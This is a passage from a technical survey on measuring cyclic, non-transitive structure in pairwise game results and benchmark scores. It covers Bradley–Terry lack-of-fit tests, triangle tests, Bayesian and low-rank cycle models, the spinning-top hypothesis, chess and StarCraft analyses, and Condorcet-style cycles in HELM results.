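2w × log(p/p̂) + 2(N − w) × log((1−p)/(1−p̂))

where p is the measured win rate and p̂ is the one that the ratings predict. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and every pair has many games, the sum over all pairs follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the dimensions of the cyclic component, and its average equals that number. Ten agents that have all played each other have 36 degrees of freedom, and the test rejects the model at the 5% level when the sum exceeds 51.

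The three-agent table from the start has one degree of freedom and a threshold of 3.84. If each pair has played ten games, with 7, 7 and 6 wins around the loop, the sum is 3.4 and the test does not reject the model. The cyclic share is about 92%, but thirty games are too few to rule out chance. With twice as many games and the same win rates, the sum rises to 6.9 and the test rejects the model (p = 0.009).

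The chi-squared distribution is a bad approximation when there are few games per pair. Running the bootstrap with this statistic instead of the share avoids that problem, and Xing reports both versions.

### Testing one triangle at a time

A rejection does not show which agents are responsible, so we can test each triangle separately. The variance of a triangle's curl is the sum of the variances of the three log-odds, and dividing the curl by its standard error gives a z-score. With ten games per pair, the triangle in the example table has a curl of 2.10, a standard error of 1.17 and a z-score of 1.8.

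A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction has a 5% probability under the Bradley–Terry model, but that holds for a triangle chosen in advance. Ten agents form 120 triangles, so about six of them will pass this threshold by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of triangles. The last column below gives the number of games per pair at which a loop with win rates of 70%, 70% and 60% has an even chance of passing:

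| Agents | Triangles | Required z-score | Games per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.96 | 12 |
| 10 | 120 | 3.53 | 39 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 4.09 | 52 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 5.12 | 82 |

Testing triangles works better than a global test when a large population contains only one cycle. Suppose all agents are equal except for three that form a loop, and each pair plays 100 games. Among ten agents, both methods have an even chance of detecting the loop if each of the three beats the next about 60% of the time. Among a hundred agents, the win rate must be about 65% for the triangle test to have the same chance, and more than 80% for the global test, because the global test adds three real deviations to the noise from almost 5,000 other pairs. The global test is better at detecting many small deviations, none of which is convincing alone. Xing's largest z-score was about 3.0, which is unremarkable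 given the number of triangles, so the evidence there comes from the global test.

Even a triangle with a significant curl may not be the source of the cycle. Singh and Davidov point out that any triangle that shares two agents with a true cycle also shares one of its links, so its curl is nonzero too. Among twenty agents, one three-agent cycle produces 51 such triangles.

### Evidence for a cycle, and evidence for an order

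The tests so far check whether the results are additive, and transitive results can fail them too. Proving a cycle takes evidence of which agent is favoured in every matchup along it, so the most even matchup determines how many games are needed. In the example table, this is C against A, which C wins 60% of the time. With about 70 games per pair, C's advantage has an even chance of being significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, whereas about 12 games per pair were enough to reject additivity.

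The opposite claim, that the agents have a consistent order, needs a separate test. Researchers have usually taken transitivity as the null hypothesis, the assumption kept unless the data contradict it. Failing to find a cycle is then weak evidence for an order, because a test with very little data will rarely find anything. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, takes intransitivity as the null hypothesis instead, so rejecting it is evidence for an order.

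Toyoda's test considers every triangle in both directions. For each possible loop, it takes the results that contradict the loop and adds up

2N × (p log(2p) + (1−p) log(2−2p))

where p is the measured win rate on that link. This grows as p moves away from 50%. The test statistic is the smallest of these sums over all possible loops, and the test accepts an order at the 5% level if it exceeds 4.23.

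For example, suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. Only the last result contradicts a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With 100 games per pair, that result adds 4.03 to the test statistic, so the test narrowly fails to confirm the order A, B, C, even though the measured win rates follow it perfectly. With 110 games per pair, the statistic is 4.43 and the test confirms the order.

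The threshold needs no adjustment for the number of agents. Adding triangles gives the test more loops to exclude before it can confirm an order, so false confirmations cannot become more likely. Toyoda proved that the worst-case error rate is the same for any number of agents as for three. The worst case has two even pairs and a third pair in which one side always wins. In simulations of this case, the test wrongly confirmed an order about 5% of the time, as intended. An older test, which assumes that no pair is close to even, made this error much more often. The older test was generally better at confirming true orders when every favourite won 55% of the time. When favourites won 65% of the time, Toyoda's test needed fewer games to reach high power, especially with 15 agents.

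### Estimating the cycles with a prior

A test returns a p-value, but it does not say how large the cyclic component is or how uncertain each part of it is. Okahara and colleagues estimate both with a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, the log-odds of i beating j are

r_i − r_j + Σ_k Φ_ijk

where Φ_ijk is the strength of a cycle through i, j and k. Ten agents have 120 of these parameters, but the cyclic component has only 36 dimensions, so many combinations of cycles would give the same predictions. The model imposes constraints that leave 36 free numbers.

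The horseshoe prior, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, assumes that most of these numbers are close to zero. Each number has a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ × λ. All 36 share the factor τ, which shrinks them together if the results look additive. Each number also has its own λ, usually around 1 but above 10 about 6% of the time, which lets a few numbers stay large if the data support them. But the free numbers do not correspond to single triangles, so several of them may need to be large to represent one real cycle.

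The newer version of the model adds covariates, which are known facts about a pair of agents. The covariates can explain part of the ratings and part of the cycles, and the remaining parameters describe the rest.

Okahara and colleagues simulated ten agents with 20 games per pair and a substantial cyclic component. Their model's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds 93% of the time without covariates and 92% with them. The intervals from a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model without cycles contained the true value only 36% of the time. They were less than half as wide, because that model treated the ratings as the only unknowns. The simulated data followed the new model's assumptions, so the results show that the method works when those assumptions hold. Twenty games per pair still left a lot of uncertainty about individual pairs. Without covariates, the interval for the cyclic part of a single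 pair was on average 1.52 wide in log-odds. An interval of that width centred on zero covers win rates from 32% to 68%.

An observer recorded 10,693 fights among ten canaries in 1936 and 1937, and fitting the model to the results revealed clear cycles. The estimated cyclic share was 43%, and every sample from the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data, contained at least one cycle. Noise can explain very little of this cyclic pattern because each pair fought 238 times on average.

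The covariates suggest a cause of the cycles. Males usually beat females, an effect of 1.77 in log-odds, but between mates this advantage disappeared or slightly reversed. In one cycle, a female beat her mate, he beat another male, and that male beat her. Sex and mating together explained 82% of the rating component but only 34% of the cyclic component.

A second dataset, with 503 interactions among nine guanacos (relatives of the llama), was inconclusive. Under the model, the probability of a consistent order was 63%. Each pair had only 14 interactions on average, and the finer distinctions among the females depended on the choice of prior.

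This probability is easier to interpret than a p-value because it applies directly to the claim that the agents have an order. But the model cannot give a useful probability for exact additivity, because its continuous prior assigns zero probability to a cyclic component of exactly zero. An analyst therefore has to decide how small a component is negligible. The method also becomes slow for large populations, because a hundred agents have 4,851 cyclic dimensions.

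### A few cycles, or a few strong patterns

Singh and Davidov assume that a few triangles generate the whole cyclic component. Their method first tests the cyclic part of each pair and flags the significant ones, while limiting the expected fraction of flags that are false. It then adds triangles to the ratings, starting with those whose three pairs are all flagged, until a lack-of-fit test no longer rejects the model. A final step can remove triangles that contribute too little.

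In one simulation with 20 items, 30 comparisons per pair and two true cycles, this approach was almost as accurate as knowing the right triangles in advance:

| Method | Total squared error | Wrong favourites among 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True cycles known | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Cycles selected by the method | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Ratings only | 6.63 | 3.76 |
| Each pair's own average | 6.35 | 8.08 |

Using each pair's own average allows for every possible cycle, but it picks the wrong favourite more than twice as often as ratings alone, because it also reproduces all the noise.

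The simulation favours the method because its ground truth contains only two cycles. The method also assumes numerical scores with equally large errors, results for every pair, and strengths that do not change. Even under these conditions, identifying which triangles are cyclic takes many more comparisons than detecting that some are.

Singh and Davidov's analysis of the 2022–23 English Premier League illustrates this difficulty. Each pair of the 20 teams played twice, and the analysis used the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each side's chances. The test rejected the ratings-only model (p < 0.001), and the method selected three triangles, including Aston Villa, Brighton and West Ham. But the first step had flagged only three of the 190 pairs, and no triangle contained more than one of them. Each flagged pair belongs to 18 triangles, so the choice of third team rests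 on much weaker evidence than the pair. With only two matches per pair, the result is better read as three surprising pairings than as three established cycles.

Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, assume instead that a few strong patterns dominate the log-odds matrix. Each pattern is a product u_i v_j − v_i u_j from the previous section, multiplied by a size λ. Lee and Chen fit the whole matrix by maximum likelihood while limiting the sum of the λ's, and they choose the limit by testing predictions on held-out games. The limit removes the weakest patterns, which are mostly noise, and shrinks the rest. Unlike fitting the u's and v's directly, this method can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best fit.

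Their error guarantee assumes that there are no draws, that sampling is independent, and that all pairs have roughly the same chance of meeting. Under these conditions, the average error in the win rates falls as the number of agents grows, even if most pairs never meet. No other method could improve on the rate at which it falls by more than a constant factor.

The method correctly predicted 76.6% of held-out results between 1,958 professional StarCraft II players, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. Only 1.9% of the pairs had met in the training data. On men's professional tennis, the method did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry, at 65.2% against 65.8%. The shrinkage may explain the tennis result, because it applies to the rating component too. Even if there were no cycles, the limit chosen for tennis would restrict the standard deviation of the ratings to at most about 37 Elo points.

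Lee and Chen also report that 70% of triples of StarCraft II players violate transitivity in the fitted matrix. This figure does not measure how common cycles are, because they test strong transitivity, which can fail without a cycle. They also give no noise baseline, and a matrix of independent random numbers would violate strong transitivity in 75% of triples. The better predictions are stronger evidence that one rating is not enough, though they don't account for when each game took place. When Tang and colleagues predicted each StarCraft II game only from earlier ones, a model with several numbers per player did worse than Elo. The two studies' models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not settle which result is right.

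### Errors that more games do not remove

All these methods treat games as independent. If a dataset recorded every game twice, the likelihood-ratio statistic would double, and ten games per pair in the example table would appear to be significant evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. Near-identical games between two programs have a similar effect, and adding more of them would increase the false confidence.

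Most of the models above don't allow ties, so analysts either drop them or count them as half a win for each side. Dropping them limits the conclusion to decisive games. Counting them as half wins can create a cyclic component in additive results. Suppose A beats B in 70% of decisive games, B beats C in 70%, and A beats C in 84%, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If half the games between A and B and half of those between B and C are ties, but A and C never tie, counting ties as half wins gives win rates of 60%, 60% and 84%, with a cyclic share of 8%. Scores also vary less when ties count as half wins, so a bootstrap that simulates only wins and losses overstates the noise.

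Agents that change over time can also produce a cycle. Suppose three equally good players take turns being in form. A plays B while A is in form, B plays C while B is in form, and C plays A while C is in form. If the player in form wins 70% of the time, the combined table is a perfect rock-paper-scissors pattern with a cyclic share of 100%, even though ratings would explain the results within each period. The tests would correctly reject fixed ratings, but the cycle would come from when the games were played, not from the players' styles. Okahara and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the canaries, because dominance between males and females could reverse in the breeding season. Analysing shorter periods separately reduces the problem but leaves fewer games per pair in each period.

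Missing pairs limit what any test can find. If the schedule has no loops, Singh and Davidov's statistic is zero whatever the true win rates are. Toyoda's test requires the same number of games for every pair, and extending it to uneven or incomplete schedules is an open problem. The Bayesian and low-rank models estimate win rates for pairs that never met, but these estimates depend on the prior or on the assumption of a few strong patterns, and there are no games between those pairs to check them against.

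The hardest case is a schedule that depends on earlier results. The bootstrap keeps the number of games in each pair fixed, as if it were chosen in advance. Suppose two equal agents play until one leads by two wins. Half of these matches end 2–0, and none ends level. A bootstrap that simulates two independent games for such a pair produces a 1–1 result half the time, so it underestimates the noise and finds cycles too often. Simulating the scheduling rule itself, game by game, would correct this, but only if the analyst knows the rule. Xing's analysis takes the platform's choice of pairs as given, so it doesn't correct for any effect of that choice.

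## How much of the results in games does one rating explain?

How well one rating explains results depends on the agents as well as the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a group with only rock and paper players has no cycle, and ratings reproduce its results exactly, but adding a single scissors player creates a cycle. Knowing something about what makes a population more or less cyclic therefore makes it easier to judge measurements from real games.

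### Traits and the expected cyclic share

In 2020, Strang and colleagues proposed a trait-performance model. Each agent has a list of traits, such as speed or aggressiveness, and all agents' traits are drawn at random from the same distribution. A fixed function f(x, y) gives the log-odds that an agent with traits x beats one with traits y. Who plays whom does not depend on the traits.

Only two numbers matter for the result. One is σ², the variance of the log-odds between two random agents. The other is ρ, the correlation between an agent's log-odds against one random opponent and its log-odds against another. For n agents and E pairs that play, the trait-performance theorem gives

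expected squared size of the cyclic component = σ² × (1 − 2ρ) × (E − n + 1)

expected squared size of all results = σ² × E

If every pair of agents plays, the ratio of the two is (1 − 2ρ)(1 − 2/n). Pure noise would produce a share of 1 − 2/n, and 1 − 2ρ is the fraction of that share that remains when agents perform consistently.

The case of three agents shows where 1 − 2ρ comes from. The squared size of their cyclic component is one third of the squared loop sum. The loop sum adds three log-odds, each with variance σ². Any two of them share an agent, which is the player in one and the opponent in the other, so their covariance is −ρσ². The expected square of the sum is therefore 3σ² − 6ρσ², and a third of that is σ²(1 − 2ρ).

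The correlation ρ is also the fraction of the variance that comes from one agent's average performance. Each match has two agents, so their averages together account for 2ρ of the variance, and the remaining 1 − 2ρ depends on the particular pairing. Therefore ρ must lie between 0 and 1/2.

At ρ = 1/2, the results are additive, so the averages explain them fully. At ρ = 0, an agent's traits don't predict its average performance, as when agents pick rock, paper or scissors at random and keep that move. Even then, a particular group need not be cyclic. Of the 27 ways three agents can pick their moves, only the 6 that include all three moves are cyclic, and the other 21 give additive results. The formula gives 1/3, which is a ratio of expected sizes, while the average cyclic share over the 24 groups with at least one uneven match is 6/24, or 25%. The difference between the two measures shrinks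 in large populations.

Most games presumably lie between these extremes. Suppose that each agent has a rating and, independently, one of three styles that beat each other in a loop. A favourable style adds 0.85 to the log-odds, enough to turn an even match into a 70% win rate. For twenty agents who all play each other, the theorem gives:

| Standard deviation of ratings (Elo points) | 1 − 2ρ | Expected cyclic share, approximately |
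|---|---|---|
| 17 | 96% | 86% |
| 87 | 49% | 44% |
| 174 | 19% | 17% |
| 347 | 6% | 5% |

The game and the styles are the same in every row, but a researcher who sampled beginners and experts together would call the game almost additive, while one who sampled only experts would call it mostly cyclic.

Having more ways to win also makes results more cyclic. Strang and colleagues gave agents between 1 and 25 traits and let a single trait decide each match, either the one with the largest gap between the two agents or the one with the smallest. With one trait, both rules reduce to a difference in ratings. As the number of traits grew, ρ fell under both rules for all three trait distributions they tried. It fell more slowly under the largest-gap rule when the distribution produced extreme values, because an agent with one outstanding trait could use it to beat almost any other agent.

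The theorem assumes that the schedule doesn't depend on players' traits, which is often false in real games. Matchmaking by rating violates this assumption, and so do players who avoid opponents they expect to lose to.

### When agents resemble each other

In the table above, narrowing the range of ratings makes the results more cyclic because the styles stay as different as before. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) explains why making agents similar in every trait usually makes the results less cyclic. A smooth f is almost linear over a small range of traits. A linear f is just a difference of ratings, so it can't produce cycles, which need terms that multiply one agent's traits by the other's.

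A simple case has two traits and

log-odds of x over y = (x_1 − y_1) + (x_1 y_2 − x_2 y_1)

The second bracket is the same kind of product that multidimensional Elo uses. If the traits vary independently around zero with standard deviation κ, the first bracket has variance 2κ² and the second has 2κ⁴, so 1 − 2ρ equals κ²/(1 + κ²). This gives 50% for κ = 1, 20% for κ = 0.5 and 1% for κ = 0.1.

Cebra and Strang proved this pattern for general smooth functions. As a population concentrates around one point, the squared rating component shrinks in proportion to κ², and the squared cyclic component shrinks at least as fast as κ⁴. They also proved that the probability that there are no cycles approaches 1.

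The exception is a point where no small change in an agent's traits gives it an advantage against an unchanged copy of itself. The linear term vanishes there, both components shrink as κ⁴, and the cyclic share need not fall, although with a single trait it still does because the product term is zero. Selection can lead a population to such a point. In one of Cebra and Strang's models, strategies spread in proportion to their success and do not mutate. The advantage of small improvements disappears as the population becomes more uniform, and some cyclic structure remains.

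In the two-trait example with κ = 0.1 and twenty agents, the true cyclic share is about 1%. But the matches are so close to even that, with 100 games per pair, noise would raise the measured share to about 60%.

Unusual agents can reveal cycles that an ordinary population lacks. Cebra and Strang mention Go, which players traditionally consider highly transitive. But researchers have trained programs that beat superhuman Go programs and lose to human amateurs.

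### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that the amount of cyclic structure in a game depends on skill. There is little at the highest level, where only a few ways of playing remain viable, and little at the lowest, because very few strategies lose to everything. There is more at intermediate levels, where many styles of similar strength counter one another. A drawing of such a game, with skill as height and the amount of cyclic structure as width, looks like a spinning top.

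Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles exist in games where both players can make enough moves before the outcome is settled. A strategy can use its early moves to identify itself, read its opponent's identity from the opponent's moves, and then win or lose according to any table agreed beforehand. In tic-tac-toe, players can send 5.58 bits each, enough for 47 strategies with any pattern of wins and losses. In Go, they can place stones on separate halves of the board in any order, which carries about 1,000 bits and allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. They acknowledge that nobody plays like this, so the proof doesn't show how cyclic an actual population is.

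The win-rate tables cover eight small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Each game started with 2,000 agents. Most used a standard look-ahead search of up to nine moves and played at random where the search could not resolve the position. Each setting was run with 50 random seeds to produce 50 different agents. Another 150 agents used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating games. Of the 2,000 agents, 900 tried to lose, so that the tables would include very weak players. Every pair played twice, once with each side moving first, and removing duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game on average. A ninth table came from 900 versions of DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar.

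Czarnecki and colleagues measured cyclic structure in two ways. The simpler one counts the rock-paper-scissors cycles each agent belongs to. The other sorts agents into layers. The top layer contains the agents in a Nash equilibrium of the win-rate table, which is a mixture of agents that no single agent beats on average. The procedure then removes those agents, finds an equilibrium of the rest to form the next layer, and repeats until no agents are left. In a transitive game without ties, every layer has one agent, while rock, paper and scissors all share a layer. Larger layers therefore suggest more cyclic structure.

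All nine tables had the predicted shape, with the largest layers at middling strength. Several artificial games and games from game theory did not:

| Game | Size of the layers |
|---|---|
| Nine tables from real games | largest in the middle, smaller at both ends |
| Game that follows Elo ratings exactly | one agent per layer |
| Rock-paper-scissors | a single layer |
| Blotto (divide 10 units among 5 fields and try to win the most fields) | grows with strength |
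| Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) | similar to Blotto |

These are shapes of curves and do not say what fraction of the results one rating would explain in any of the games.

### How the choice of agents shapes the top

In almost any table, the strongest and weakest agents would belong to fewer cycles than those in the middle. An agent in a cycle of three beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so the number of its cycles is at most the number of opponents it beats times the number that beat it. Among 1,000 agents, that limit is about 250,000 cycles for an agent that beats half the others, about 47,000 for one that beats 95% of them, and zero for one that beats them all.

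The layers do not have this built-in limit, but they depend on how many agents there are at each level. Czarnecki and colleagues showed this with a random game. They gave each of 1,000 agents a strength from a bell-shaped distribution and added a random effect to each pair. The random effects were equally large at every level of strength, yet the game formed a spinning top. They attribute this to most agents having middling strength, which creates more chances for cycles at that level.

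They present the random game as a possible model of real ones. Because the random game also produces a spinning top, the shape is weak evidence for the original idea that differences in style matter less as players improve. When they instead spread Elo ratings evenly from 0 to 2,000 and added noise, the result was not a spinning top. The two artificial games differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the distribution of strengths is important to the shape.

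The board-game agents did not evenly sample strengths or styles. Changing the random seed alters a shallow search much more than a deep one, so this way of generating agents produces more variety among the weaker ones. At the top, agents that always draw with each other can share a layer without any cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues also note that their choice among possible equilibria may make the top layers larger than necessary.

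The researchers are most cautious about AlphaStar. They would have expected to see only the upper half of the spinning-top shape, because none of AlphaStar's versions tried to lose. But training taught later versions to beat earlier ones, and the earlier ones never learned to defend themselves, so they look designed to lose. The table therefore reflects AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II.

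For tic-tac-toe, a lower bound on the length of the longest cycle can be calculated without sampling. This bound falls quickly when all strategies have to search more deeply. That supports the narrowing upper half of the spinning-top shape, but the actual cycles could be much longer than the bound.

### Human chess by rating level

Human players might differ from search programs, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, applied the same two measures to online chess. They used games from Lichess for 2013 to 2020 and from the Free Internet Chess Server for 2019. They cite over a billion games, but for Lichess they sampled 120,000 per month.

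In every year and on both sites, layer sizes and cycle counts peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700, and the layers were never much larger than 50. Most players have ratings in that range, and many complain of getting stuck there. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may be one cause, because improving would require learning to beat many different styles. They recommend studying a wider variety of openings.

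However, each row of their tables is a range of ratings rather than a single player, and each entry is the average score of everyone in one range against everyone in another. Individual styles mostly average out, so a cycle here would mean, for example, that players around 1500 beat those around 1490, who beat those around 1480, who beat those around 1500. Chance seems a much more likely cause of such a cycle than style of play. A ten-point rating advantage gives an expected win rate of 51.4%, and without draws, it takes nearly 5,000 games to separate that from 50% by two standard errors. Neither measure subtracts the cycles that chance produces.

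Missing results may also affect the shape of the curve. When two rating ranges had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score that Elo predicts. Those scores are always transitive, and gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. This could help explain why cycles peak at the ratings with the most players. Simulating additive players with the same number of games and the same filling rule would show how much of the pattern remains without real cycles.

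*JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a xiangqi (Chinese chess) program, reports the same pattern among human players. It also groups players by rating, so the same doubts apply. Neither study shows how often individual players form cycles, because averaging over thousands of people can hide real cycles as well as create false ones.

### Counts, layers and shares can disagree

Neither cycles nor layers can stand in for the cyclic share. Three made-up tables, two of them familiar from earlier, show how far apart the measures can be:

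| Table | Cycles of three | Largest layer | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordered agents, each beating the next clearly and all lower ones barely | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| Thirty agents in ten groups 200 Elo points apart, with a cycle of 51% win rates in each group | 10 | 3 | under 0.001% |
| Three agents, each beating the next 99% of the time | 1 | 3 | 100% |

Ratings predict almost all the results in the table of thirty agents, even though every agent belongs to a cycle. They predict very few in the table of ten agents, which has no cycles. Ratings can therefore explain nearly all the results in a spinning top, or very few of them.

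Cyclic shares are hard to compute from the board-game tables. The agents are deterministic and each pair played two games, so in many pairs one agent won both, which makes the log-odds infinite.

### Chess and StarCraft II players

In 2023, Bertrand and colleagues applied their disc decomposition to the same collection of tables and to human players. For Go and AlphaStar, the strongest product in the log-odds matrix was transitive. These games can still have a spinning-top shape, because weaker products can produce cycles. The decomposition improved on Elo's predictions of hidden results more in games that they considered cyclic, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker.

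Their human data came from two sources:

| | Chess | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Lichess, August 2019 to May 2020 | tournament results from the site Aligulac |
| Games | over 4.7 million | over 1.7 million |
| Players | over 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Who is included | players rated 2400 or more, against players rated 2200 or more | tournament players |

To reduce noise, Bertrand and colleagues kept only pairs of players who had played each other many times. In chess, the transitive pattern was strong at thresholds of 60 and 70 games per pair, and the product became fully transitive above 80. In StarCraft II, it looked less transitive than in chess even above 200 games. They conclude that both games are transitive, and that chess is more so than StarCraft II.

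Raising the threshold reduces noise, but it also removes links from the comparison graph, because each link is a pair of players who have met often enough. The 40,000 chess players could form 800 million pairs, so very few pairs can have met 80 times. A graph with few loops can contain few cycles, so the results could look more transitive at higher thresholds even if the players themselves are not. Counting the loops that remain at each threshold would help to separate this effect from the reduction in noise.

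The difference between the games is also uncertain. The chess players are all strong, while the cycles Sanjaya and colleagues reported were among players rated 1300 to 1700. In StarCraft II, players choose one of three races with different units. Bertrand and colleagues combined results across races, so a player who changes race against certain opponents is a mixture of several agents.

Even when agents have a transitive order, one rating may not be enough to explain their results. Tang and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of about 200 chess programs in which the Bradley–Terry model fit poorly.

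### Eight datasets of individual games

In 2025, Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on the eight datasets described earlier and rejected it in all of them (p ≤ 0.001). In every dataset except the language-model one, they split the games at random and fitted ratings to one part. They then fitted new ratings to the other part, adding the two players' old ratings as extra predictors, each with its own coefficient. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the old ratings should add nothing.

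These rejections are poor evidence of cycles. The new ratings can already account for any effect of the difference between the old ratings, so the extra predictors can only capture an effect of the sum of the old ratings. These predictors improve the fit if the first-listed player does better than expected when both players are strong. In chess, if White is listed first, an advantage for White that grows with skill would be enough to cause a rejection. If the order of the names is random, the test cannot detect cycles at all, because swapping the names reverses the result but leaves the sum unchanged.

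Their prediction scores, given earlier, are better evidence of how much one rating explains. In all six games between human players, a single rating improved on a coin toss as much as any tested method did. But the richer models had little data from which to learn the remaining cyclic component, so it may not be small.

The Hearthstone data are much denser, with an average of about 178 games per pair of decks. The best single rating achieved a little under half the improvement of the model with products. Since the cyclic share is roughly the fraction of the possible improvement that ratings miss, this suggests a share of about 55%. Noise does not inflate this estimate in the usual way, because the models predicted each game before being trained on its result. The estimate is still rough, because both models lose some accuracy while they learn and may not be the best of their kind. The cycles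 are also weak in absolute terms, since the size of the improvement implies that the favoured deck typically wins only about 56% of the time.

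## How much does one score explain when agents are tested on tasks?

Researchers test many AI systems on the same tasks instead of against each other, and collect the scores in a table with one row per agent and one column per task. Balduzzi and colleagues treat the tasks as opponents, so they can split this table in much the same way as a log-odds matrix.

### Skill, difficulty and a remainder

In this split, the score of agent i on task a is

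S_ia = s_i − d_a + e_ia

where s_i is the agent's skill, d_a is the task's difficulty and e_ia is the remainder. If we first subtract the overall average from every score, the best fit in squared distance is easy to find. An agent's skill is its average over the tasks, and a task's difficulty is its average over the agents with the sign reversed. The remainder then sums to zero along every row and every column.

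In the comparison graph, agents link only to tasks, so there are no triangles. The shortest loops go from one agent to a task, to a second agent, to a second task, and back to the first agent. Such a loop sums to zero if the first agent leads the second by the same margin on both tasks. Skill and difficulty therefore reproduce the whole table only if the gap between any two agents is the same on every task.

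Balduzzi and colleagues have an example in which the gaps differ a lot:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 |

The squared differences between the scores and their overall average of 85 add up to 514. Skill accounts for 6 of this and difficulty for 12.7, leaving 495.3.

To find out how much one score explains about the agents, we have to leave difficulty out:

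skill share = n Σ s_i² / (n Σ s_i² + Σ e_ia²)

Here n is the number of tasks, and the skill share is 6/501.3, or 1.2%. One minus the skill share is the counterpart of the cyclic share.

A task's difficulty cancels when we compare two agents on that task, so it doesn't indicate which agent is stronger. If task 1 became 50 points harder for every agent, the gaps between agents would not change, and skill would still account for 1.2% of the table. But skill and difficulty together would account for 91% instead of 4%. Reporting 91% as the share explained by the agents' ratings would credit the ratings with differences in task difficulty.

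If the agents are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the expected skill share is 1/n for n tasks, or 33% for three. The share in the example is lower because the agents that do better on tasks 1 and 2 do worse on task 3.

With so little behind it, the order of the averages is fragile. Adding a near-copy of task 3, on which the agents score 77, 84 and 98, lowers A's average to 83.75 and raises C's to 87.5, so the order reverses. (Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues tried on Atari games, is meant to prevent this.)

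### Specialised abilities in the remainder

The singular value decomposition writes the remainder as a sum of products:

e_ia = σ_1 u_i v_a + σ_2 u′_i v′_a + …

Each term gives one number to every agent and one to every task, and the terms are ordered from largest to smallest size σ. This is the Schur decomposition from multidimensional Elo, applied to a matrix in which both agents and tasks are players.

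In the example, the first term accounts for more than 99.9% of the remainder. Its task numbers are −0.26 for task 1, −0.54 for task 2 and 0.80 for task 3. The agents' numbers, multiplied by σ_1, are −14.6 for A, −2.0 for B and 16.7 for C. C therefore specializes in task 3 and A in tasks 1 and 2, while B is nearly a generalist.

The remainder can be large because agents specialise, but also because some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others do. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes three statistical models that separate these effects. In the Rasch model, which is the additive case, the log-odds of a correct answer are the language model's ability plus the question's easiness. The two-parameter model multiplies ability by a slope that differs between questions, so the gaps between language models vary, but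 a language model with higher ability still has the better chance on every question. The third model, LSIRM, gives each language model and each question a point in a shared space and adds a term for the distance between them, so different language models can have the best chance on different questions.

### How counting wins creates a cycle

Suppose that three agents have these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
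|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. If we count each of the three tasks as a game, each agent beats the next in the cycle 67% of the time, and the win-rate matrix has a rock-paper-scissors pattern with a cyclic share of 100%.

No single task contains a cycle, because each one puts the agents in a clear order. Differences in average score can't form a cycle either, because the averages act as ratings. The cycle appears only when we ignore the margins and count wins, so it isn't evidence that the agents counter one another as rock counters scissors. Pooling votes over different prompts can produce the same kind of cycle when people compare language models.

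This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with tasks as voters and agents as candidates. In 1785, Condorcet described three voters who each rank three candidates consistently, while a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings.

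Averages avoid the paradox by using the sizes of the scores, but this requires all tasks to be scored in a common unit. If we multiplied all scores on task 1 by ten, the averages would become 11, 8 and 5, and A would look like the clear winner, even though the win counts would stay the same.

The remainder can be large without producing a cycle, as can the cyclic component. In the earlier example, the skill share is only 1.2%, but A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each on two tasks out of three.

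### Accuracy, speed and length in HELM

Common units are hardest to find when the columns measure different things. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied results from HELM, a framework that records several measures for each language model. They used its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and let each measure cast one vote between every two models. On formal logic, the votes form a cycle:

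| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The vote doesn't account for the size of each difference, so GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by being 0.08 seconds faster and giving answers 0.17 bytes shorter, even though it is 25 percentage points less accurate.

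Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. That figure overstates how common cycles are, because a subject counted if it had even one, and they searched every combination of three of the six measures and three models with complete data. With 22 models, there are about 30,000 combinations per subject.

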